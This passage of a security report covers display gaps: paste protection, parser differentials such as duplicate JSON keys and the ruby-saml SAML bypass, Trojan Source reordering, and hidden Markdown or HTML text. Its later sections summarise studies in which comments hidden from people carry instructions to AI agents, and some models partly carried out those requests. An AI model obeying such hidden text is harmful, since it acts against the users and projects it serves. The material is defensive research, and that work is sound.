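Wardle (2026) examined the protection in *No Paste for You!*. Before the paste goes through, macOS sends Apple's security service a message that identifies the source program and the program about to receive the text. Apple doesn't let other companies' security tools receive this message. Wardle's free tool, BlockBlock, had offered a similar check since February 2026, but it has to watch for the Command and V keys instead, which he considers less satisfactory.

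A second protection in macOS 26.4 covers every terminal program and acts after the paste. Apple's malware scanner follows the processes that the command starts, checks the network addresses they use against a list of known malicious sources, and can block behaviour that matches known malware. This doesn't depend on the user's judgment. But it may miss an assistant's mistake, such as a command that deletes the wrong folder, because the command needn't contact a suspicious server or resemble a known attack.

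### What the other checks can catch

Malwarebytes recommended pasting a command into a text editor first, or choosing Show Clipboard in the Mac's Finder. Either check takes little effort and exposes both hidden text and any text a script has substituted. The user should then copy the command again from the editor, because a page may have changed the clipboard since the first paste. The editor should also be graphical. Ayrey warned that a page could put control characters on the clipboard to exploit Vim, a terminal editor that treats many keystrokes as commands.

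Origin labels help software decide when to be cautious. Lawrence compares them to the mark that Windows has put on files from the internet since 2003. Internet Explorer began adding a page's address to copied text in 2011, and Chromium and Firefox now do something similar in their own formats. A terminal on Windows could read these labels and ask for confirmation when the text came from an untrusted site. But Lawrence points out that almost all pastes are harmless, and a warning on every one would be annoying.

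A label also identifies only where the text was last copied. If the user passes the text through an editor, as Malwarebytes advises, the new copy no longer carries the web page's label. With AI-fix pages, the label may be accurate but misleading, since the address belongs to a well-known AI company. In a genuine conversation with an assistant, the label would likewise name the assistant's website, even if the model had copied the command from a stranger's page.

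Warnings based on newlines are narrower. Windows Terminal shows one when the pasted text contains a line break, which addresses the danger that Ayrey demonstrated. Lawrence objects that the warning works only if users suspect an attack and don't simply press Enter. ClickFix pages include instructions on what to press, which users have read before the warning appears. Chromium and Firefox now block pasting by default in their developer consoles, where people once pasted scripts that took over their Facebook accounts. This is practical for a tool that most people never open, but a terminal that blocked every paste would be of little use to the people who work in it.

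The Swiss federal cyber security office, BACS, advises people never to paste commands from an unknown source into a terminal. It says one of the best protections is knowing that a legitimate website would never ask anyone to enter system commands by hand. Following this advice would stop most ClickFix attacks, but people often see ordinary websites that do ask this. In 2016 Malwarebytes found many sites that gave a Terminal command for showing hidden files, and some told readers to copy and paste it. Howard Oakley, in *macOS 26.4 Paste Protection*, says that search engines and AI assistants have since encouraged the habit by answering questions about the Mac with commands to paste instead of explaining which menus and settings to use.

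## Programs that read the same text differently, 2013 to 2026

Someone who checks a pasted command on the shell's own command line is looking at the text the shell will run. But often one program parses the text to display it, and another parses it again to act on it. If the two programs interpret the text differently (a parser differential), a person can approve one meaning while the second program acts on another. The checker can also be a program, such as a filter for unsafe web content or the part of a website that verifies logins.

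### Where the differences come from

Some differences come from the specification. If a format's rules don't cover a case, or only recommend a way to handle it, two programmers can follow the rules and still write parsers that disagree.

Other differences come from error recovery. A parser can reject malformed input or try to repair it. Browsers repair it, because so many web pages contain mistakes that a strict browser would be useless. If a filter repairs a page differently from the browser, it checks a different page from the one the browser displays.

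Lenient decoding causes trouble even earlier, when a program turns bytes into characters. The byte FF never occurs in valid UTF-8. Suppose a file name consists of "no", the byte FF and "tes.txt". One program drops the bad byte and gets `notes.txt`, another substitutes a replacement symbol, and a third rejects the name. If the first program checks names against an approved list and the second opens the files, the first checks `notes.txt` but the second opens a file with a different name.

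Programs can even differ on where a line ends, because Unicode has several line-ending characters. Leroy and Davis (2023), in *Unicode Source Code Handling*, a draft of the Unicode Consortium's guidance, describe an editor that starts a new line at the character U+2028 and a compiler that doesn't. The reviewer sees a comment (a note that the compiler ignores) with a safety check on the line below. The compiler treats the check as part of the comment, so the program runs without it. Leroy and Davis want editors and languages to recognise the same line endings or, failing that, languages to reject the ones they don't recognise, even inside comments.

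### A payment with two amounts

JSON is a text format for structured data, and many agents use it for tool calls. A JSON object is a list of names with values, such as this payment order:

`{"payee": "garden shop", "amount": 50, "amount": 500}`

The name "amount" appears twice. What the order means depends on the parser:

| Parser | Amount |
|---|---|
| Keeps the first value | 50 |
| Keeps the last value | 500 |
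| Keeps every pair | 50 and 500 |
| Rejects duplicates | none, because it reports an error |

Suppose an order lists the amount twice, first as 50 and then as 500. The approval page uses the first value, and the payment program uses the last. The page shows a payment of 50 to the garden shop, the customer approves it, and the program pays 500. An order with the single amount 50 would have produced the same page, so this is a display gap. Dynamic linking would expose it because it ties the payment code to the amount on the page, but a digest of the order wouldn't, because both programs received identical bytes.

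RFC 8259, the internet standard for JSON published in December 2017, says that names within an object "SHOULD be unique". In such standards, "should" is a strong recommendation that allows exceptions. The RFC warns that software behaves unpredictably when it receives an object with duplicate names. Many parsers report only the last value, others report an error or fail to parse the object, and some return every name/value pair.

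The uncertainty is older than that standard. *JSON Lesson* (2013), a blog post, compared three definitions of JSON. The one on json.org didn't mention duplicate names, an earlier internet standard recommended unique names, and the JavaScript standard let a later value overwrite an earlier one. That June, JSON's creator, Crockford (2013), wrote in *JSON Duplicate Keys* that he wanted parsers to either reject duplicates or take the last value, preferably the former. He would have preferred to forbid duplicates outright but thought it was too late. RFC 8259 didn't adopt his rule.

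Hatlen (2017), in *Use last-wins strategy for duplicate keys in JSON objects*, reported that the MySQL database kept the first value of a duplicate key and discarded the rest, and asked its developers to keep the last one instead. In October 2025, Fótyék (2025), in *RFC Errata*, complained that RFC 8259's recommendation contradicts ECMA-404, a parallel JSON standard that has no such recommendation. The errata reviewer rejected the complaint the next day, so the two standards still differ.

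### HTML that changes when a browser parses it again

Webmail programs and chat assistants display HTML from strangers or a model. They usually pass it through a sanitiser first, which parses the HTML into a tree of elements, removes scripts and other unsafe parts, and serialises the rest (writes it back out as text). The browser then parses that text again to draw the page.

The second parse doesn't always give back the same tree. For example, a script can build a paragraph inside another paragraph, which serialises as:

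`<p>one<p>two</p></p>`

HTML text can't express nested paragraphs. When a browser parses a `<p>` element written inside another, it closes the first paragraph at the second `<p>` and turns the leftover `</p>` into an empty paragraph, which produces three paragraphs in a row.

Here the change affects only the layout. In more serious cases, text that the sanitiser treated as harmless data, such as part of a comment or an image description, becomes active markup after the second parse. In *mXSS Attacks* (2013), Mario Heiderich and colleagues described a family of these cases, in which the sanitiser checked the tree correctly but the browser then built a different one. They found them in all three major browser families of the time and demonstrated them in several webmail products.

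A sanitiser that runs in the browser can avoid the second parse by passing on the checked tree instead of its text. Another fix is to make the text harder to misread. In 2025 the HTML standard changed its serialising rules so that browsers also escape `<` and `>` inside attribute values, the settings attached to a tag. This prevents one common kind of misreading, but other markup can still change on a second parse.

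### Two XML parsers in one login check

With single sign-on, an employee logs in to the employer's identity provider, which then confirms their identity to other websites. SAML, a common standard for single sign-on, sends this confirmation through the employee's browser as a signed message in XML, a markup language for data. The website has to check the signature because the employee could otherwise change the name in the message to someone else's.

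The signature protects the name in two steps. The assertion is the part of the message that identifies the user. A separate block, SignedInfo, holds a digest of the assertion, and the identity provider signs SignedInfo. The website must therefore check that the signature matches SignedInfo and that the digest in that same SignedInfo matches the assertion.

ruby-saml, an open-source library for websites written in the language Ruby, used two XML parsers for this job. GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* (2025) traces which parser supplied which part:

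| Check | Found with Nokogiri | Found with REXML |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | SignedInfo | the signature value |
| Digest | the assertion | the expected digest |

Both parsers found the same signature block in an ordinary message, but in some documents they found different ones. The signature check then passed on a genuine SignedInfo, while the digest check compared a forged assertion with a digest that nobody had signed. Each check worked correctly, but nothing ensured that both used the same block. As a result, anyone with one valid signature from an organisation's identity provider could log in as any of the organisation's users.

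GitHub came across the problem while deciding whether to adopt the library. A researcher known as ahacker1 reported a working case in November 2024. Eight days later, Peter Stöckli of GitHub found a second one that got past the planned fix for the first. According to the GitHub Security Lab advisory, one case arose from how the parsers handled document type declarations, which can define parts of an XML file's structure, and the other from namespaces, which distinguish elements from different vocabularies.

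The fixed versions, 1.18.0 and 1.12.4 for an older release line, appeared in March 2025. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-25291*, the developers added a check on document type declarations, fixed the namespaces used in searches and separated the work of the two parsers. They kept both parsers because removing one would have broken software that depended on the library. GitHub considered the missing connection a more basic fault than the second parser. If the library had taken the digest from the SignedInfo whose signature it was verifying, it would have been secure in this case even with two parsers.

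Later findings supported that diagnosis. PortSwigger's *The Fragile Lock*, published in December 2025, reports that version 1.12.4 rejected malformed XML and document type declarations, but that the parsers could still differ in how they interpreted a well-formed document without such declarations. *CVE-2025-66567 Detail*, in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes the earlier fix as incomplete.

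PortSwigger also found a failure in canonicalisation. XML can encode the same content in several ways, so a signing program first converts the content to a single agreed encoding, called the canonical form, and calculates the digest from that. *CVE-2025-66568* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, explains that the conversion could return an empty string when it failed. ruby-saml then calculated the digest of the empty string as if the conversion had worked. INCIBE lists version 1.18.0 as the fix.

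The same conversion problem affected software in another programming language. SimpleSAMLphp's *Signature bypass vulnerability* (2025) attributes the vulnerability to a bug in libxml2, the underlying XML library, and tells users to update the component that checks signatures. PortSwigger names two other signature tools that were not vulnerable, so a failed conversion doesn't have to lead to a false login.

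### How source code can display out of order

Programmers review one another's code before it goes into a product, and increasingly review code written by models. Reviewers see the characters in display order, while the compiler processes them in stored order. In *Trojan Source* (2021), Boucher and Anderson showed that someone can write code that looks like a sensible program in either order but behaves differently in each.

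The method uses Unicode's invisible direction characters, called bidirectional controls. One of them, RLI, starts a stretch of right-to-left text, and another, PDI, ends it. If a file stores

`RLI a b c PDI`

the screen shows `c b a`. A further control, LRI, starts a left-to-right stretch. Software moves each such stretch as a single block, so someone can nest them to change the order of whole words while keeping every word readable. A file that stores "old" before "new" can display "new old".

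A compiler would normally report an error if it found these characters in the middle of an instruction. But most languages allow any characters in comments and in strings, the quoted pieces of text that a program handles as data. The display algorithm knows nothing about programming languages, so it can move text across the visible boundary of a comment or string. Its effect stops at the end of the line. Boucher and Anderson describe three results:

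| Technique | What the reviewer sees | What the compiler processes |
|---|---|---|
| Commenting-out | a check that will run | a comment containing the words of the check |
| Early return | a comment containing the word "return" | an instruction to leave the function at once |
| Stretched string | a short string followed by a comment | one longer string, which no longer matches in a comparison |

In one Python example, a bank account holds 100 and the displayed code subtracts 50, but the balance stays at 100 because the function ends before the subtraction.

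The lookalike variant uses characters that look the same and needs no reordering. Boucher and Anderson wrote two functions that both appeared as `sayHello`, one with a Latin H and the other with the Cyrillic letter of the same shape. A reviewer who sees a call to `sayHello` can't tell which one will run. A programmer who switches keyboards can mix up such letters by accident. Leroy and Davis show a short C program that appears to fill a whole table with zeros but fills only its diagonal, because one loop counter is a Cyrillic letter that looks like i.

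### Languages and tools tested

The first announcement, a post titled *Trojan Source* on the Cambridge security group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, listed eight languages: C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go and Python. The paper's 2023 version adds SQL, Bash, Assembly and Solidity, a language for smart contracts. The reordering worked in all twelve. In many, the early return looked odd on screen because the comment's end marker appeared backwards. Solidity's compiler already rejected some bidirectional controls, but it accepted the ones that create movable blocks.

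Lookalike function names worked in ten of the languages, all but Assembly and Solidity, though the GNU compilers for C and C++ stopped with errors. Rust's compiler warned about mixed alphabets but still produced the program. Names that differed only by an invisible character mostly failed, because nearly every compiler reported an error.

Boucher and Anderson also opened the reordered code in ten editors and on three code-hosting sites, using Windows, macOS and Ubuntu where the software was available. Visual Studio Code and Atom showed the misleading version on all three systems, and so did GitHub, Bitbucket and GitLab in Chrome and Firefox. Sublime Text ignored the controls, and IntelliJ displayed them. Some editors' results varied by system. Emacs, for example, showed underscores on macOS but the misleading text on Windows and Ubuntu.

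Syntax highlighting, which colours comments differently from code, exposed the trick in some editors for some examples. But Boucher and Anderson doubted that most developers would notice an odd colour, and an attacker could choose a version that looked right in the target's editor. The cursor also jumps when someone moves through the affected line with the arrow keys, but few reviewers do this in a long change.

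GitHub searched more than a billion commits (saved code changes) from January to mid-October 2021 for direction controls with no matching end. It found 7,444, of which 98.8 per cent were false alarms. Many of these probably came from tools that insert direction characters carelessly. The remaining 1.2 per cent included a security tool's test example, JavaScript deliberately made hard to read, and two cases of people who had received the confidential warning trying the technique in public. Rust's developers searched every package ever submitted to their public collection and found no sign of the technique. It was therefore rare in public code before publication. The searches don't cover private code or later years.

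### The disclosure and what followed

Boucher and Anderson sent their first reports on 25 July 2021 and kept the findings confidential for 99 days. They contacted nineteen organisations. All confirmed receipt, and nine eventually committed to a patch. Some organisations dismissed the report at first because it didn't resemble any familiar flaw. Reports that named a specific product at risk worked best. Five organisations paid rewards averaging about $2,246.

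The US-based coordination centre CERT/CC gave the vendors a shared discussion board and brought in three more. In October, MITRE gave the reordering and lookalike methods separate entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and assigned both to the Unicode specification. That made sense, since Unicode's display rules were working as written, but it didn't settle which program should change. The paper records these responses:

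| Tool | Change |
|---|---|
| GitHub | warning banner and visible codes for bidirectional controls |
| Bitbucket | visible codes for the controls |
| GitLab | marks the controls and possible lookalikes |
| Visual Studio Code | marks the controls and possible lookalikes by default |
| Emacs | highlights suspicious uses of the controls |
| Rust compiler | stops with an error if code contains unescaped controls |
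| GCC, the GNU compiler collection | warns about misuse by default |
| LLVM, a rival compiler project | adds checks to a separate tool, clang-tidy, to avoid slowing the compiler |
| Java | no change, because its team considers this a problem for editors |

Opponents of a compiler check argue that separate tools can do the checking and that compilers should stay fast. Boucher and Anderson reply that many compilers already warn about well-known dangers, and that a compiler check protects people whatever editor they use. The case for a compiler check is stronger when the reviewer's editor is unknown, as in most open-source projects. But the error appears when someone builds the code, which may be after the review.

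Boucher and Anderson first suggest banning bidirectional controls from source code. A programmer who needs one in a displayed message can write it as an escape sequence. They prefer a narrower rule that bans only controls not closed within the same comment or string, since a bilingual comment may need them. On the project's website, *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible* also recommends that compilers warn about names that confusingly mix alphabets.

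### Unicode's guidance on source code

The Unicode Consortium took a different view of the controls. Leroy and Davis say that forbidding them isn't the solution, because ordinary Hebrew letters can cause the same confusion. In one of their Ada examples, a line with no invisible characters appears to loop from the first letter of the Hebrew alphabet to the last. The display reverses the order of the two letters. The stored range runs from the last letter to the first, so the loop never executes.

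Their examples also show that the narrower ban on unmatched controls misses right-to-left marks, because each is a single invisible character with no end marker. Two such marks can make a Rust instruction that shifts bits to the left look like one that shifts them to the right.

Leroy and Davis recommend that editors lay out code by its structure. The editor divides a line into units, such as a name, a quotation mark or the contents of a string, and puts them in the order that the programming language requires. Hebrew words inside a string still run from right to left, but they can't change where a neighbouring instruction appears. To deal with lookalikes, Leroy and Davis recommend that languages treat equivalent spellings of a character as the same and that checking tools warn about confusable names.

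Code also appears in emails and terminal messages, which are displayed without regard to its structure. Leroy and Davis propose a conversion tool for these cases that removes unnecessary direction characters and inserts the correct ones. A project can require this conversion for every change, so that the code displays properly even in a poor review tool. The conversion works only if the language accepts direction marks between units. Ada has allowed them since 2012, and Rust accepts the two simplest marks wherever it accepts a space.

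In a talk, Leroy (2023) traced the work from Twitter exchanges in November 2021 to publication in September 2023. The Unicode Consortium then invited comments until January 2024 on a correction about comparing names without regard to capitalization. The guidance is a separate standard, and software can conform to Unicode without following it, so in 2026 a reviewer's protection still depends on a project's programming language and tools. Someone reviewing Rust code on GitHub has two layers of defence, while someone reviewing Java code in an old editor may have none.

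### Using one parser for the view and the action

The most direct way to prevent a parser differential is to parse once. The payment program would parse the order, show the customer the resulting amount and pay that same amount from memory. It wouldn't matter which of the two values the parser kept, since the customer would see the amount being paid.

The two programs often belong to different companies or are written in different programming languages. A sanitiser on a server can't easily share a parser with every visitor's browser. Using the same library on both sides helps, but different versions or settings may still read the same text differently. Existing users can also make it harder to remove a parser, as they did for ruby-saml's developers.

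Developers who can't share a parser can compare results instead. While evaluating ruby-saml, GitHub used its own tool, Scientist, to run two implementations side by side and record any differences. Scientist always uses the established implementation's result, so it detects disagreements without blocking them. An approval system could also refuse any input on which the two implementations disagree. That would stop the payment with two amounts, but only if the comparison included the parser that the payment program uses.

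A single parser also does nothing for lookalike letters, which it passes to the screen unchanged.

### Rejecting ambiguous input

A strict checker rejects anything that parsers might interpret differently. For the payment order, it would report the second "amount" as an error and show no approval page. This is a good rule for a new system that controls its own input. It would reject little legitimate data, because software that writes JSON rarely has a reason to repeat a name. A model that repeats one by mistake can try again.

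The rule is harder to apply to established formats, since a browser has to accept almost any HTML. A strict parser also protects only against the ambiguities its author thought of. Version 1.12.4 of ruby-saml rejected two kinds of suspicious document but was still vulnerable to others.

The error must also stop the process. GitHub points out that Nokogiri doesn't halt when it finds malformed XML. It adds the error to a list that the calling program has to check. The empty string in ruby-saml came from a similar fault, because the library treated a failed conversion as a valid result.

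### Rewriting the text before review and use

A system can also accept loose input, parse the original bytes b, discard them, and serialise the result to an unambiguous canonical form c. For JSON, a canonical form would have unique names in a fixed order and one way of writing each number. The reviewer then sees V(c), and the consumer must receive c.

Suppose the system uses a first-value parser, so that c contains only the amount 50, while the payment program still takes the last value:

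| The page draws its view from | The payment program receives | Page shows | Program pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| the original | the original | 50 | 500 |
| the rewritten order | the original | 50 | 500 |
| the rewritten order | the rewritten order | 50 | 50 |

In the second row, the developers have added a rewriting step, but it doesn't help. The view accurately shows c, while the program still acts on the original, b. The program would do the same thing with either text only if C(c) = C(b), which requires the rewriting parser and the payment program to parse b the same way, and the original problem was that they don't. Once the program receives c, this difference no longer matters, because the rewriting has removed the second amount.

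The consumer must still interpret c as the system intended. The sanitisers of 2013 sent browsers their rewritten HTML, but this approach failed because browsers parsed it into a different tree. A canonical form therefore needs to be simple enough that every likely consumer parses it the same way. Plain JSON without duplicate keys comes much closer to this than HTML.

Rewriting can also alter the data. JavaScript's ordinary number type can't hold 9007199254740993 and stores 9007199254740992 instead. If the original number identifies an account, the rewritten order refers to a different one. The system should rewrite before the review, so that the person can notice the changed digit. If it rewrites after approval, the text the person reviewed may again differ from the text the program uses.

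Signed data needs more care, because a signature on the original bytes won't match a rewritten version. XML signatures avoid this by signing a digest of the canonical form, so a change in spacing inside a tag doesn't invalidate the signature. But a program can verify the canonical form and then read the user's name from the original document. GitHub advises taking information only from the exact part whose signature the program has verified.

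## Formatted pages that show only part of the text, 2014 to 2026

A program may parse a document correctly and still not display all of it. Markdown and HTML let writers include comments that don't appear on the formatted page, link a word to an address that isn't shown, and collapse a long passage under a heading. Most people use these features for good reasons, but someone who reviews only the formatted page may approve text they haven't read.

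Markdown had no precise definition for its first ten years, until MacFarlane and others published the first version of CommonMark in 2014. GitHub (2017) released a formal specification of its own dialect because details such as line indentation varied between programs and could make similar documents look very different. The dialect includes all of CommonMark, but the specification doesn't cover the cleaning GitHub does afterwards, so it doesn't fully determine what appears on the page.

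Chat programs convert a model's answers in much the same way, and their developers must decide how to handle any HTML in them. If an answer contains the comment `<!-- check the date -->`, the program can pass it to the browser, which hides it, delete it, or display its characters as ordinary text. The reader sees the comment only in the third case. To check what a particular assistant does, a user can ask it to write a harmless comment outside a code block, then copy the answer into a plain-text editor and compare the copy with the displayed answer.

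### What the source holds and what the reader sees

GitHub's *Basic writing and formatting syntax* recommends HTML comments for hiding content from the formatted page. Other tools have their own marks for this. For example, the documentation program Retype removes anything between two pairs of percent signs, which GitHub would display as ordinary text.

Markdown has no comment syntax of its own, but an unused link definition works as a comment. Alexander, in *Markdown comments syntax*, gives the form `[//]: # (a note)` and confirms that two common converters leave the note out of their HTML. According to It's FOSS, the line defines a link called `//` with the address `#` and the note as its title. Since nothing in the document uses that link, the converter has nothing to display.

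An ordinary link shows its text and hides its address. The text can look like an address, so `[example.com/guide](https://example.org/)` appears as "example.com/guide" but opens example.org. Hovering over the link on a computer usually reveals the real address, but a phone has no pointer to hover with. Links to other files in a GitHub project can also lead to different places, because GitHub adjusts them to the branch (version of the project) the reader has open.

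The HTML element `<details>` creates a section that stays closed until the reader clicks its heading. CSS can hide text more thoroughly. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) lists ways to remove text from the layout, shrink it, match its colour to the background, make it transparent, clip it, cover it with an image or move it off the page. A custom font can also draw every letter as a blank. GitHub strips out CSS, but other Markdown viewers may apply it, according to a reply to vitaly-t's question *Hidden markdown text on GitHub*. A paragraph that a reviewer can read on GitHub may disappear in another viewer.

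A long line can hide text without any special markup. Code blocks often scroll sideways instead of wrapping long lines, and some systems hide the scroll bar until the reader starts to scroll. If a command has a long run of spaces in the middle, its second half may be outside the visible part of the box, with no sign that it is there.

| Construct | What the source holds | Shown by default | What a copy, export or file write passes on |
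|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | `<!-- check the date -->` | nothing | a copied selection omits it; a Markdown copy or file write keeps it |
| Unused link definition | `[//]: # (Check the date.)` | nothing | a Markdown copy or file write keeps it; a copied selection or HTML export omits it |
| Link | `[guide](/url1)` | guide | plain text copied from the page has only "guide"; Markdown and HTML keep the address |
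| Collapsed section | a heading and its contents | the heading | a file write or export keeps both; a copied selection may omit the contents |
| Text hidden by CSS | the text and a style rule | nothing, or a faint trace | a selection usually omits text removed from the layout but includes text that is only recoloured, shrunk or covered |
| Long line | the whole line | the part that fits | the whole line |
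| Folded diff | every changed line | the file's name and a control to open it | accepting the change applies every line |

Copied text can also contain invisible characters. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 130 of them in posts and documents on LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub, and all of them survived copying and pasting from every site. In PDF files, only 20 could stay invisible and still be recovered.

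### A README with a missing paragraph

Suppose a user asks a model to write a README, the introductory file of a software project, for a program that prints notes. The model adapts one from an older project:

```
# Notes reader

This program prints a file of notes.

<!-- summary
This program prints a file of recipes.
-->

To try it, open the example file.
```

The project also has a build script that prepares its download page. The script looks for a comment that starts with "summary" and uses the paragraph inside as the program's description.

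1. The user reads the formatted README, which shows a heading and two correct sentences, and approves it.
2. The agent saves the Markdown source, including the comment.
3. The build script reads the saved file and finds the summary.
4. The download page tells visitors that the program prints recipes.

This is a display gap because the user would have seen the same page if the comment had said "notes". It can occur without an attacker or a parsing error. The build script and the page both treat the comment as its author would expect.

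If the user selects the README's text on the page and pastes it into a file, the file won't include the summary and the script will have no description to publish. If they use a button that copies the Markdown, the file will include the old summary.

On GitHub, the user could have clicked Code at the top of the file to see the source. GitHub's code-review page also shows Markdown changes as source unless the reviewer switches to the formatted version. The error is therefore easiest to miss in a chat window or on the project's front page, where people normally read a README.

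Projects put data for other programs in comments. One user replying to vitaly-t's question wraps a block of settings in a comment on GitLab, so that a program can read it without cluttering the discussion. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, examined READMEs in which a classifier had flagged hidden text as possibly aimed at AI systems. Almost a thousand of the 1,864 projects carried tags for documentation generators or notices not to edit generated text. The programs that read such markers were ordinary build tools, not AI agents.

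### How often hidden text reaches other tools

Nakibly and Babo searched about 142.7 million GitHub issues (reports and requests), pull requests (proposed code changes) and comments from August 2025 to September 2026. After they filtered out routine markers from known bots and apps, 3.4 per cent contained hidden text. Hidden text also appeared in 5.1 per cent of the READMEs in the two million projects with the most stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Most of the hidden text was harmless, such as notes to editors and disabled passages.

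They found 2,281 issues, pull requests and comments with hidden text aimed at an AI system. Two thirds of these were messages from projects to their own agents, for example to claim a task so that another agent would leave it alone. Others set the language of an AI reviewer's comments or asked agents to identify themselves. Only 43 were attacks. In one harmless case, a pull request contained a complete plan for splitting up the work, labelled as invisible to human reviewers. The people and the agent reviewing that change therefore had different information.

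A person who posts hidden text may not have written it. GitHub copies a project's template into each new issue or pull request, including the template's comments. Of the 13,141 items that looked relevant after two rounds of automatic classification, 60 per cent had no hidden text other than what came from such templates.

Nakibly and Babo tested whether the attacks could work by giving all 43 to five models, with imitation tools that couldn't do damage. One small, fast model carried out at least part of the hidden request in eight cases, and the other four models never did. None of the five complied when the comments were removed. Each model had one attempt at each item, and its instructions only approximated those of the real projects, so the test doesn't show how often a deployed agent would fail.

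Other work confirms that text missing from a reviewed page can influence an agent. In *When Skills Lie*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied Skills, which are files of instructions that an agent loads for particular tasks. After reading a comment that was invisible in a Skill's formatted version, two models proposed actions nobody had requested. eSecurity Planet's *GitHub Copilot Flaw Exposed Private Code in CamoLeak* describes a similar flaw, since fixed, that let hidden text in a pull request's description reach GitHub's Copilot Chat.

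Pages outside GitHub also contain text that readers don't see. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two indexes of internet-connected machines for instructions aimed at AI systems. They confirmed 15,387 cases and classified 87 per cent as invisible to people. About 70 per cent of the instructions were in places that browsers never display, such as comments, metadata and the headers that a server sends with a page.

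When instructions were in a displayable part of a page, Khodayari and colleagues opened the page in Chrome, waited 30 seconds for it to load, and checked the text's size, colour and position. Low contrast was the most common way of hiding the text, with 2,397 cases. There were 1,860 cases of covered text, 1,802 of text outside the visible window and 1,358 of very small text. Many pages combined several methods.

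Some of this text may have been readable. The contrast test counted anything below a ratio of 4.5, the minimum that web accessibility guidelines set for ordinary text, so it could include pale grey letters that many people can still read. Readers may also have been able to scroll to some of the text outside the window. These doubts don't apply to the 70 per cent that browsers never display.

Converting a page to plain text makes the problem worse. It keeps the hidden words but removes the markup that separates them from the rest of the page. When Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages with planted instructions, the instructions succeeded in up to 8 per cent of trials with smaller models that received plain text. The rate was 0.2 to 1.1 per cent when the models received a version that preserved the page's structure.

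### Different rules for people and agents

GitHub's formatted pages omit HTML comments that remain in the underlying file. For Copilot cloud agent, which writes and changes code in a project, GitHub says that it removes hidden characters from users' input, including HTML comments in issues and pull request comments. This brings what the agent reads closer to what people see in a discussion. The agent also never receives comments from people without permission to change the project. But GitHub's rule on hidden characters doesn't mention the project's own files, such as the README in the example.

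The CamoLeak flaw affected Copilot Chat, a different product from the same company. Users therefore can't assume that two assistants with the same name treat hidden text alike, or that an assistant reads the same version of a discussion that the website shows.

GitLab also leaves HTML comments off the page, according to the reply about settings. GitLab has displayed generated files differently from GitHub. KotlinIsland, in *Minimize diffs of files matching `linguist-generated` in .gitattributes*, complained that GitLab 15.8.1 showed these files in full even though projects had marked them for folding. Paskal, in *Keep certain files from displaying in diffs*, proposed folding them by default.

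### The case for folding long files

On GitHub, a project can mark a file as generated by adding a line such as `search/index.json linguist-generated=true` to the settings file `.gitattributes`. GitHub then hides the file's changes in diffs by default. It also leaves very large diffs closed until the reviewer loads them.

Folding saves reviewers a lot of scrolling. KotlinIsland complained about "massive lock files", which list the exact version of every package a project uses. thoughtbot's *Automatically Collapse Generated Files in GitHub Diffs* describes a project made with Unity, a tool for building games, that marks five kinds of generated file. The collapsed diffs take up much less space, and a reviewer can still open them with a click. If a change includes thousands of generated lines and twenty that a model wrote, showing everything makes the twenty harder to find.

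But some generated files still need human review. A settings file in Chromium's repository turns folding off for certain generated code, because the generator also updates comments and examples that may be wrong. The "generated" label also doesn't prove that a generator produced the file. A model might edit a lock file directly, and GitHub would still fold it.

A build server can check a generated file by running the generator again and comparing the result with the submitted file, byte for byte. If they match, the reviewer can concentrate on the generator and its input. This works only if the generator always produces the same output from the same input. Reviewers also need to look at changes to `.gitattributes`, since one line there can determine what later reviews show.

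### Removing hidden text before anyone uses it

As with the rewritten payment order, removing HTML comments helps only if the consumer receives the cleaned version. In the README example, the program could delete the comment before showing the page and save that same version. The build script would find no summary, and the project's developers would notice that the description was missing. They could then put the description in the visible text or in a separate file that the user can review.

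Nakibly and Babo point out that removing all comments would break projects' own messages to agents, along with reviewer settings and notices in templates. They recommend filtering by author, so that an agent receives comments from the project's members and approved bots but not from outsiders. Such a filter is sensible for public discussions, but it wouldn't catch the outdated summary in the README, because the file came from the user's own assistant and would count as the project's own text.

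An HTML filter also misses unused link definitions, because they are Markdown. Wang and colleagues state the aim more broadly, as either letting people review all the text that a model reads or removing the hidden parts before the model receives them. The same rule would work for a build script.

### Showing everything, or allowing less

A review page can open every collapsed section, wrap long lines and show each link's address beside its text. This reveals a lot for little effort when the document is short. It doesn't reveal comments or unused link definitions, which have no visible form to expand. In a long document, a closed section is less risky if its heading gives the number of lines inside and the reviewer must open it before approving the document, although the reviewer may still open it without reading it.

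Another option is to support only a small part of Markdown, such as paragraphs, lists, emphasis and code blocks, and display everything else exactly as written. The comment in the README would then appear on the page with its comment markers, and the user could see the word "recipes". Silently deleting unsupported markup would create the same gap again. A small subset also avoids features that move text, such as GitHub's footnotes, which appear at the bottom of the page wherever the author wrote them.

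A Markdown subset suits chat answers and short messages, which rarely need more. It is less practical for a public README, where people expect images, tables and collapsible instructions. Using a subset also reduces the differences between programs, because two converters are more likely to render a paragraph the same way than an obscure combination of lists and HTML, but developers still have to test the converter they use.

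### Comparing the page with the source

Software can also look for text that is in the document but missing from the page. Murray's PhantomLint does this for PDF and HTML files. It first looks for passages that resemble instructions to an AI system, using a list of common phrases. For each suspicious passage, it takes a picture of that part of the page and reads the picture with optical character recognition (OCR), which turns images of text into characters. If T is the set of words in the document's text, O the set that OCR can read and S the suspicious part of the text, the tool reports

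S ∩ (T \ O),

that is, the suspicious words that don't appear in the picture. The tool doesn't need to know how someone hid them.

PhantomLint found the hidden instructions in all 26 of Murray's test documents, which covered nine hiding methods, and in all 113 real documents with hidden instructions. It did not flag six documents whose instructions were visible. Among 3,257 accepted papers from a machine-learning conference, it wrongly flagged three, mostly because OCR had trouble with accented or very small text. Murray found most of the real documents by searching for well-known phrases similar to those on the tool's own list, so its perfect detection rate on them may not hold for instructions with unusual wording.

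OCR can also read text that people can't. It recognised letters in a shade of white almost identical to the background, so Murray added a step that blurs low-contrast areas first. The tool also took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper, which is acceptable for checking a batch of submissions but too slow for checking every answer in a chat window.

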